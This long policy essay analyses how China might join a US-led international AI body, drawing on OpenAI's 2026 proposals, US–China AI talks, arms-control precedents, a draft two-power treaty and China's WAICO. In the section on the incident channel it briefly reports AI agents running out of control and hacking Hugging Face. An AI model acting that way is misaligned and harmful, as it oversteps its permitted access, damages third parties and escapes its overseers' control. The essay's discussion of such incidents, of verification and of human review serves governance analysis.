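# Bringing China into a US-led international AI body: leadership, membership, voting and the lessons of arms control

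## The proposals, and where Washington and Beijing stand

A US-led international AI body would be an organisation of states that sets common rules for advanced AI, with the United States holding more formal or practical control than any other member. No such body exists. On 13 May 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters in Washington that OpenAI would support creating one and that China could be a member.

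The hard part of setting up a US-led international AI body is deciding China's place in it. China belongs to many international organisations that have a dominant member, but membership is harder to settle when the prospective member is a rival power. Here that means a state that is in strategic competition with the leader and strong enough in the technology to defeat the body's purpose from outside. Rules that exclude such a state will not cover some of the systems they exist to govern, but a rival that joins will want a say that the leader may not want to give. Governments faced versions of this problem with nuclear energy, chemical weapons and satellites. The arrangements they made are probably the best evidence on what might work for frontier AI, the most capable general models at any given time.

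### OpenAI's idea, from May to September

Lehane was asked about the summit that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping were about to begin in Beijing. He said the United States could use its lead in AI to create a global governance mechanism, according to *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. He compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which includes China. He suggested starting by connecting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models, with the AI safety institutes that other governments are setting up.

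Those two suggestions are quite different. The IAEA has a treaty, a governing board and inspectors, whereas a network of institutes needs only scientists to compare test methods. The IAEA comparison is itself ambiguous, because the agency does two separate jobs. It publishes safety standards for nuclear plants, which are largely advice to governments, and it runs safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A body modelled on the safety standards would require little of China or the United States, while one modelled on safeguards would send inspectors to at least some members.

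The reported remarks don't make clear which of these Lehane had in mind, what leadership would consist of, how members would vote, or what would happen to a member that broke the rules. He was talking to reporters rather than presenting a draft, and he spoke tentatively of having countries "including China, potentially participate". It was also unclear whether the Trump administration would want such a body, since White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

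Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the idea in more detail in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his proposal for a forum that would establish accepted standards, provide impartial analysis of AI systems' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules".

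The offer of access is new, and it matters because the forum could provide frontier AI to governments that kept its rules and withhold it from those that broke them. Washington already has some control over who gets American models. In June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, to withdraw two of its models temporarily. So the United States could lead such a forum in practice even if its formal vote counted for no more than any other member's. But access can only influence a state that wants American models and cannot build good substitutes at home, so it would have less influence on China than on almost any other state.

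Altman wanted the forum to include government representatives, independent technical experts and others, but the reported passages do not cover how votes would be divided among them. SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question. Inspectors can visit an enrichment plant or examine an aircraft, but outsiders can see very little of what happens inside the data centres where developers train frontier models. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued the same week that the G7 governments should accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. SiliconANGLE's account of Altman's article does not mention China. The closest it comes is his point that the IAEA operated while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. Altman's call for American leadership is also in some tension with his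 argument that no single country should dominate the technology.

On 9 September OpenAI's Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities, managing risk, preserving human control and deciding when development should slow or stop. This was milder in form than what OpenAI had sought earlier, because it proposed no organisation to do the work. It was bolder in one respect, since a shared rule on when to stop would be a major commitment for two rivals, though Lehane did not name China.

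OpenAI published its standards proposal twelve days later, on 21 September. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan for the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models, working through CAISI and national industry bodies. Much of the concern is with recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI systems that take over more of the work of developing their successors. The standards could cover how to measure the amount of automated research inside an AI company, which automated processes should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents on a common severity scale. OpenAI ruled out licences, mandatory review before release and approval requirements. National governments would decide whether and how to write the standards into law.

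That answers the enforcement question in a way, because each government enforces at home whatever it chooses to adopt. Votes would barely matter, since a state that was outvoted on a standard could ignore it.

The September plan is more specific about membership than its predecessors and less welcoming to China. It builds on safety institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. China is not on that list. OpenAI said the standards should not favour particular companies or countries, so a Chinese developer could presumably follow them, but that would not give China a role in writing them. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) calls the plan a coalition, a word that suits a group of partners better than a body that includes a rival.

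The May briefing therefore remains OpenAI's clearest statement that China could be a member. OpenAI may since have retreated towards what the White House would tolerate, or it may see standards as the first stage of something larger and be starting with the institutes that already exist. OpenAI's undated web page *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* fits the second explanation slightly better. It describes a network of national institutions that would share methods, accept one another's evidence and give governments a common technical understanding to act on. The network could in principle expand to include a Chinese institute, though OpenAI does not propose that there.

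### What the two governments have agreed

Washington and Beijing have been working on something much smaller. Before the May summit, US officials said they would explore a new channel for regular discussion of AI with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September. China's Commerce Ministry described this as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Trade consultations are an odd setting for AI talks, and perhaps a fragile one, since a dispute over tariffs could interrupt both.

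Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents. He hoped to begin work on protocols that would give both governments a shared view of the main risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state actors. In a recent case, AI agents ran out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the incident and added that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

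Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. As it closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the incident channel, and the Chinese government issued its own list of outcomes.

The two summaries overlap but differ on the dialogue's name, status and timing. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House as saying that the countries had "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and that both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of artificial intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the technology as a whole. The official Chinese list of eight points, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), mentions no change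 of name, and its seventh point uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout. Xinhua's English version, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), also uses "artificial intelligence". It says the two sides agreed to establish a dialogue, not that they had established one, and puts the next round in November, whereas the White House promised it by November.

The two governments used different names for the subject in their published accounts of the same conversation. This is hardly a dispute, but a treaty has to define what it covers in words that every party will sign.

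Washington and Beijing also seem to differ on where the talks might lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in line with the administration's wider opposition to international AI rules. In Sina's *中美元首会晤后首场蓝厅记者会 记者们都在问什么* (2026), Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the same dialogue as promoting AI that is beneficial and open to all around the world. Beijing also has its own body to offer, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, whose founding agreement governments signed in July.

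The announcements left out most of the details needed to use the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. The United States had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but each government would still decide for itself whether an incident qualified. Nearly two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. In it, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization,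 a Beijing think tank, gave the most favorable reading, seeing the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable.

The leaders met again on 19 November, talking for an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit that China was hosting (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent had raised expectations for the meeting nine days earlier, when he looked forward to the two sides sharing methods for testing advanced models, alongside the direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

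Bessent afterwards announced an agreement on a different issue, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He said in one sentence that the two presidents had agreed people had to take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another he described a considerably narrower commitment, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. His remarks do not settle which commitment Xi accepted, whether officials held the separate AI dialogue session due that month, or whether the incident channel is working yet.

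BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, went further in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), reporting that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It did not specify the guardrails, and the phrase does not appear in AsiaOne's report of what Bessent said. The claim deserves some caution until one of the governments publishes a text.

The rest of the visit showed that the rivalry had eased little. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation in Shenzhen, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Back in Washington, Bessent said American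 laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A channel and an organisation

Even a fully working incident channel would fall far short of what Lehane described in May. A channel connects two governments and needs no voting rule because it makes no decisions. There are no inspectors, so each government learns only what the other chooses to tell it, and either can withhold a warning it ought to give. These limits help explain why the two governments could agree on a channel, because neither had to concede anything about who leads.

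An international organisation is a legal entity separate from its members, and most have a similar structure. A founding treaty, sometimes called a statute, convention or charter, sets out the body's purpose, who may join, how members vote, who pays and how a member can leave. An assembly of all the members, often meeting once a year with one vote each, typically approves the budget and elects most or all of a smaller board. The board meets more often and makes many of the decisions that directly affect members, so states care a lot about who sits on it. A secretariat of permanent staff does the daily work, including any inspections, under a director chosen by the members. The IAEA's assembly is the General Conference, its board is the 35-member Board of Governors, and its secretariat is in Vienna under a director general.

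A country can lead an international body in several ways. It can write the first draft of the treaty, hold a guaranteed seat or extra votes on the board, pay the largest share of the budget, or supply the director. It can also lead under equal formal rules by owning the technology everyone else depends on. OpenAI's phrase "US-led" could cover any of these, and China might well accept some and refuse others.

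Most of the evidence on how rivals share such a structure comes from four bodies. The IAEA, founded in 1957 after negotiations that included the Soviet Union, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997. Members of the convention renounce chemical weapons and accept inspection.

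The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is a forum where 65 member states negotiate arms-control treaties. It has no treaty of its own to enforce. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned and ran the first global communications satellite system. It had nothing to do with arms control, but it is the closest of the four to what Altman proposed, because the United States openly led it and had the technology the other members wanted.

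## Deciding which tasks need China inside the body

Whether a US-led AI body needs China depends largely on whether its work is more like running a satellite system or banning chemical weapons. A satellite system can carry its members' telephone calls whether or not a rival power joins, but a ban on chemical weapons is worth much less to its members if a rival power stays out and keeps its arsenal.

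Economists call a service like the satellite one a club good, because members can enjoy it without outsiders and can withhold it from them. A limit on dangerous AI development is not a club good, because if one capable state ignores it, every other state faces the risk from whatever that state builds, including those that made sacrifices to comply. OpenAI's proposals touched on both kinds of work, so this section considers the possible tasks one at a time.

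### Five possible tasks

China's membership matters least for setting shared technical standards, the core of OpenAI's September plan. The United States and its partners would benefit from agreeing on how to measure a model's capabilities even if Chinese developers measured them differently. Their results would be less comparable with Chinese ones, but Chinese companies could adopt the published standards without China having a vote on them. If members decided by consensus, admitting China could do harm by letting it block decisions the other members supported. The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, decides by consensus, and critics have accused Russia of single-handedly blocking updates to its control lists (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

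China's absence would matter more if the standards became burdensome to follow. Nobody gains much by using a nonstandard unit of measurement, but a developer that skips a month of safety testing can release its model a month earlier.

Scientific assessment of AI's capabilities and risks can also go ahead without Beijing, because much of the evidence is public and Chinese and American scientists already work together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety research. But without the Chinese government, an assessment would lack unpublished information about Chinese systems, and Beijing could more easily dismiss the conclusions. Including China is risky because some of the work is sensitive. Tests of whether a model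 can help someone make a biological weapon draw on national security secrets, and some safety techniques also make models more capable. An assessment panel could probably include Chinese scientists and leave the most sensitive tests to national institutes.

The US and Chinese governments have already agreed on a channel for reporting incidents without creating an organisation. If the body's reporting system excluded China, members would still learn about one another's accidents. The system would miss accidents in Chinese laboratories, however, and a runaway agent like the ones that hacked Hugging Face could cross borders. But a detailed report can also show a rival how to cause the same failure on purpose. Linking the body's reporting office to the existing channel might give members most of the benefits of Chinese membership.

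China's absence does the most damage to limits on dangerous development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a US-Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would last longer, though the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but even if they are off by a factor of two or three, a limit that omits China would not hold for long.

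But membership is not enough without verification. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly developed biological weapons, and the convention had no inspectors to detect it. A rival inside an unverified agreement may be more dangerous than one outside it, because the members who comply may become less watchful. Verification exposes secrets on both sides, but research into verification methods carries less risk. Bucknall and colleagues list this research, along with shared protocols, among the subjects that may best suit cooperation between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements during the Cold War.

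Joint development of advanced AI is the riskiest task to share with China. Chinese engineers would learn whatever their colleagues learned, which could narrow the American lead, and either side could hide a back door in shared infrastructure. Rivals have worked together on expensive projects such as the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that is nine years behind schedule, but neither gives a partner much that it could use as a weapon. A project without China would have less money and talent but could still deliver the technology to its members, as in the "Intelsat for AGI" (artificial general intelligence) that the research organisation Forethought has proposed. It would not end the race, because China would have strong reasons to continue its own programme. Ending the race would also require a limit on development outside the project, and China would have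 to agree to that limit.

### What the theory of institutional design predicts

The political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argued in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that states design institutions deliberately, choosing membership and voting rules to suit the problem they are trying to solve. It may be an enforcement problem, in which members can gain by cheating, or a distribution problem, in which several agreements would work but each favours different states. Governments may also be unsure what the others want or what any agreement will lead to.

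The theory consists of sixteen conjectures that draw on game theory but are not formally proved. Other scholars checked them in eight case studies, and Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) compared the results in *Rational Design*. Six of the conjectures concern who joins the institution and who controls it.

| Circumstance | Predicted rule | Case studies that addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Members have strong reasons to cheat | Narrower membership | Three against, two of them with qualifications |
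| Governments are unsure what the others want | Narrower membership | Two in favour |
| States disagree sharply over who gains | Wider membership | Three in favour, one of them with qualifications |
| Many states are involved | Less control for each state | One against |
| Some states contribute far more than others | More control for those states | One weakly in favour |
| Consequences are hard to predict | More power to block decisions | Two in favour |

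The prediction about cheating would count against admitting China, but it did worst of all the predictions. Koremenos and colleagues explain why with an example. If German factories dump chemicals in the Ruhr and the Dutch suffer downstream, an agreement that leaves Germany out solves nothing. Dangerous AI developed in the United States or China could likewise harm the other country. The pollution research also found that polluters try to block or avoid institutions that rely heavily on sanctions, since they expect to be the ones sanctioned. China would presumably feel the same about a body that relied mainly on cutting off its supply of chips.

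A limit on AI development would also have a severe distribution problem, because the level of the limit would determine how much of the American lead survived. The theory then supports both a small membership, to prevent cheating, and a large one, to spread the gains. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that no membership rule can do both. One response is to add other issues to the bargain, so that a state that loses on one can gain on another. For China, those issues might be chips or tariffs.

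The conjecture most relevant to American leadership is that states whose behaviour is vital to an institution demand more say in it, and that other members agree in order to keep them in, as the UN's members did for the permanent members of the Security Council. The United States is the vital contributor if a body's main job is to share American models, but both countries are vital if the job is to limit AI development, and it is hard to see why China would then accept a smaller vote. American leadership is therefore easiest to justify for the tasks that need China least. Because AI is hard to predict, both governments also have a reason to want a veto.

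The evidence on control is thin, as Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge, and none of the eight studies dealt with arms control between two leading powers. Still, the one case that supports the conjecture about contributors is suggestive. In the European Payments Union, which began in 1950, the United States supplied the hard currency and obtained majority voting on the managing board, but each European government could veto the board's decisions through a separate organisation.

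### Who should come first

Washington could begin with governments that already share its approach and admit China later. A small group of partners would agree faster, and strict entry conditions would reveal something about China's intentions. The World Trade Organization, for example, makes applicants change their domestic rules before they join, which a state planning to cheat is less likely to do. Strict conditions might also reassure Beijing while it was still outside. In a formal model of NATO's expansion, demanding criteria make an alliance's growth less provocative to an outside power because they show that the alliance is not expanding as fast as it could, though Russia's reaction to the actual expansion gives some reason to doubt this.

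A weakness of this plan is that the founders would write the rules before inviting China, and institutions change slowly. Japan and Germany still have no permanent seats on the Security Council because of decisions made in 1944 and 1945. China also has an alternative in WAICO. Supporters can reply that the founders could postpone the provisions that matter most to Beijing, and that technical standards are fairly easy to revise. That reply works well for standards but poorly for limits on development, because Chinese laboratories would keep working while the founders waited.

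A universal body would avoid the insult of a late invitation. It would also leave developers fewer places to escape the rules. Koremenos and colleagues say a practical reason to include states is that they might evade or undermine the rules if left out. But bodies with many members have trouble changing course. Commodity agreements among forty or so countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G7, and AI rules would need revision more often than either. The usual remedy is to let every country join but have a small board make most of the decisions, as the IAEA does. That makes a universal body workable, but Washington and Beijing would still have to settle how much power each has on the board.

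Starting with only the United States and China would address that question directly. Their consent matters most for limits on development, and they have already begun to establish regular contact. Besides the AI incident channel, they agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as the Associated Press reported.

A body with two members can stop working because of a quarrel about something else. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had a joint commission that decided by consensus. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, and President Vladimir Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. The United States and China could quarrel over Taiwan or trade. Defenders of a two-power start can point out that the commission under the earlier START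 I treaty had settled its disputes, and that both governments promised to keep to New START's numerical limits after the suspension. But Wasil and colleagues note that without inspections it was harder to confirm that they were doing so.

China need not be admitted at the same stage for every task. Washington could write standards with its partners now, keep a place for a Chinese institute, and negotiate limits with Beijing separately. A collapse in one negotiation would then be less likely to bring down the other, but Washington would find it harder to offer something in one in return for restraint in the other. On balance, separate negotiations look better at this stage, mainly because work on standards can start without waiting for an agreement on limits that may never come.

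### A draft with two founding members

In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the two-power approach into treaty language. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be built safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

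The draft mainly limits how many arithmetic operations a developer can use to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to reach the lower figure and two years to reach the higher one. Any larger cluster would have to be in a monitored facility.

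These numbers were already strict in 2025, when some existing models had exceeded the ceiling, and would have to become stricter over time. The draft cites research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year, so a ceiling set in late 2025 would need to be about a third as high a year later to have the same effect. This is also why the draft restricts research into better training methods.

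An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The council appoints the director-general of a technical body, sets and funds the budget, and approves inspections of suspected sites. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the director-general can tighten some limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

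Requiring both members to agree protects the limits well, because neither government can loosen them alone, but it works much less well for inspections. The draft makes no exception for the government under suspicion, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country do its own verification with its intelligence agencies. As a last resort, it authorises "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Such actions are an alarming substitute for an inspection between two nuclear powers, and they are probably the weakest part of the design.

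Other states could join the agreement without joining the council. They would accept the same limits and could suggest amendments, which the council would have to consider but could reject. Adding a council member would seem to need both founders' consent, since changes to the governance structure require an amendment and the council adopts amendments by consensus. States would have a considerable incentive to join the agreement, because only parties could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also mention security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, as well as sanctions for reluctant states. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without being a party, as it does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

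The authors want as many countries as possible to join, but they want only a few to have a say in changing the rules, so that the coalition can respond quickly as the technology develops. This fits the rational design theory, which predicts that arrangements become less flexible as the number of parties grows. But the other members would have very little power. A French or Indian laboratory planning a medium-sized training run would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the premises. The authors recognise that economically or militarily powerful states will join only if the agreement suits their interests, and they leave the council's composition to negotiation.

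Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once, and they wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They sketch one possible route, starting with a joint declaration, then secure communications and advance notice of large training runs, then verification trials before any treaty. The September incident channel and the November understanding on military AI resemble the early steps, although Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the military commitment will work.

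The paper accepts that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the proposed agreement. The United States would also give up formal leadership of the body, since it and China would have identical powers on the council.

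## What would keep China out

Chinese officials object most often to arrangements that rank one state above the others. Giving China equal powers on a two-member council would answer that objection, but few versions of a US-led body would go that far. Beijing has also made other complaints, and it has worries about chips, secrets and Taiwan that careful drafting could ease but not remove.

### Objections in China's official texts

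Beijing set out most of its position in October 2023 in a short declaration, the Global AI Governance Initiative. It claimed that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and supported talks within the United Nations on an international AI institution. Premier Li Qiang then presented a thirteen-point action plan in July 2025. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, list the plan's principles as benefit to the people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation.

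The demand for equal sovereignty is mainly a problem for the voting rules. China would object to extra votes for the US, to a guaranteed board seat for the US but not for China, and probably to a permanent American director. It could also object to binding limits. In a position paper for a UN meeting in July 2026, China asserted every country's right to choose its own path in developing digital technology, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Taken literally, that right would rule out a ceiling on training runs. But China has accepted treaty limits on its weapons when it could consent to them first.

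China accepts unequal rules in other international bodies. It has a veto in the UN Security Council. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded, it holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions. It probably objects to ranking below the United States, so it might accept a board that gave both countries privileged seats, but not one that gave a privileged seat only to the United States.

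China's preference for the United Nations matters for the founding clause and for who sends the invitations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance. Iraq's representative, speaking for the "Group of 77 and China", a bloc of developing countries, told the assembly that these countries must take a full part in shaping AI governance (Huanqiu, 2025). Each state has one vote in the General Assembly and most members are developing countries, which suits China. A body that Washington set up by inviting its partners would not have a majority of developing countries.

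This objection seems weaker than it sounds, because China's own AI organization is outside the UN system. Its founders addressed this by pledging to follow the purposes of the UN Charter. The founders of a US-led body could make the same pledge and have the body report to the General Assembly each year, as the IAEA does.

China's opposition to exclusive blocs would affect the rules on admission and access. In June 2026 a Chinese official told reporters that the country rejected "closed and exclusive development models" and technological monopolies, according to China Daily. The Global Partnership on AI, launched in 2020 mostly by advanced economies, defines itself partly by its members' shared democratic values, and China could hardly join a body with such a test. Altman's proposal to share technology with participants that follow the rules would exclude states for their conduct rather than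 their politics, but Beijing would probably not see the difference if American officials decided who had broken the rules. China would find it easier to accept a vote of the members, based on evidence it could examine.

The demand that development and access rank beside safety concerns the purpose clause and the budget. A body that dealt only with frontier risks would give most developing countries obligations and little else, and China presents itself as their advocate. Guey and colleagues tried to measure the difference in emphasis by scoring fifteen AI governance bodies and documents. Their index adds up the weight each one gives to sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracts the weight it gives to rights and safety:

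orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

China's proposed organization scored +2.0, the American-led network of AI safety institutes −1.0 and the European Union's AI Act −2.0. The formula treats safety as the opposite of development, which makes the two sides look further apart than they need be. China's action plan includes both. A body that took both seriously would score near zero, as the UN's panel and dialogue already do.

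This is probably the easiest of the four objections for Washington to meet. An AI body could follow the IAEA's example and offer poorer members training, computing power and access to models alongside its testing.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said that any willing government could join and that the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) noted that no country formally announced that it would join for nearly a year afterward.

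On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The other signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia, Cuba and ten African states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres told the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and Xi described the organization as China's answer to the call of the Global South.

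The Beijing news site Qianlong (2026) reported that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. By November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

Legally, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization with its seat in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI's development beneficial, safe and fair. Caixin Global (2026) confirms that it operates outside the UN system.

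Signing a treaty usually commits a government only to consider it, and ratification makes it binding. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, in a decision that Sina published. Three days later, the Foreign Ministry said China was the first to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify Beijing (Sostav, 2026). The Chinese and Russian announcements do not give the number of ratifications needed to bring the agreement into force. WAICO has a secretariat in Shanghai but was still settling its leadership and governance after the first signings, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

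The rules on admission, voting and money do not appear to be public. The legislature's decision is one sentence long and does not include the agreement's text. A state television report, carried in Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), lists the agreement's subjects as purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. It gives no voting formula, only a promise that members will uphold sovereign equality, and it does not mention finance. A commentary from CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster, credited WAICO with voting rights for companies and a tiered, phased path to membership. But it appeared within days of Li's proposal, a year before anyone signed the agreement, and official announcements since then have not repeated either claim. Votes for companies also seem at odds with the equality of states.

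This secrecy weakens Beijing's case a little, because until Beijing publishes the agreement, outsiders cannot check whether China has given itself the kind of privileges it would oppose in a US-led body.

More is known about WAICO's intended work. The state television report puts help with AI skills and access first, through training, joint research and technical cooperation. WAICO would also match countries' needs with suppliers, encourage open-source development and support the UN's role. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards to these tasks. Chinese officials have promised that membership will not unnecessarily constrain any country's AI or affect its cooperation with others. They have not announced inspections or limits on development.

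### A competitor or something to trade

WAICO overlaps most with a US-led body in setting technical standards, the task for which China's membership matters least. If WAICO produces its own standards, Chinese companies will have less reason to adopt American ones, and so will governments that buy Chinese systems or build on free Chinese models. Xi has also personally backed WAICO, so if China joined a US-led standards body soon afterwards, it could look like an admission that WAICO was not enough.

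WAICO and a US-led body would hardly overlap on limits to dangerous development. WAICO cannot restrain OpenAI or Anthropic, but a body that included the United States might give China some say over what American laboratories build, which China has good reason to want.

Beijing could also use WAICO to bargain for a seat with real powers in the US-led body. It could offer to have WAICO's members recognise that body's safety tests, or propose that WAICO take charge of training and access while the US-led body handled frontier risks. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is an encouraging precedent, since China founded it without leaving the World Bank, and the two banks have financed projects together. But writing a standard together is harder than financing a project together. Washington also may not want to bargain. The State Department has drafted a letter warning partner governments against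 "duplicative initiatives", though according to The Next Web it was still unsent in August.

WAICO therefore probably makes China less likely to join a US-led standards body. It should matter much less in a negotiation over limits, where the obstacles are strategic.

### Chips, secrets and Taiwan

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. To Beijing, the restrictions suggest that the United States, which already uses its control of a key technology to slow China down, might use leadership of an AI organization for the same purpose.

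The export restrictions also give China a reason not to disclose where its chips are, which an agreement to limit large training runs would require. If China declared its large data centres, American officials would learn which restricted chips had reached it through smugglers or foreign subsidiaries, and how well its own chips were replacing them. Washington could then use that information to tighten the controls. Negotiators could forbid members to use inspection data for export enforcement, but China would have to trust the United States to comply.

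Chinese officials also have reason to fear that common rules would preserve an American lead. China faced a similar problem in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty's terms were the same for every country, but they would have held China back far more than the other three, because those three had already tested in the atmosphere many times and China had not tested at all. Beijing denounced the treaty as an attempt to keep a nuclear monopoly, and it exploded its first bomb, in the atmosphere, in October 1964.

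The analogy with AI is imperfect because China had no bomb in 1963, whereas its AI laboratories are months behind the American ones. The fear of a freeze therefore counts against some limits much more than others. If the ceiling on training were set above the level both countries had reached, Chinese developers could keep catching up until they reached it. A ceiling at or below the current American level would be harder to accept, because American companies would keep the models they had already trained. Beijing would object even more to a licensing rule under which mostly American experts judged whether each new Chinese model was safe.

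Both governments fear inspection, but the weaker side often has more to hide. China has long published very little about its nuclear forces, partly because uncertainty about a small arsenal makes it harder to attack. Inspectors at a Chinese AI data centre might see which chips it uses, how efficiently they run, and perhaps whether the armed forces are a customer. They might also report weaknesses that Beijing wants to hide.

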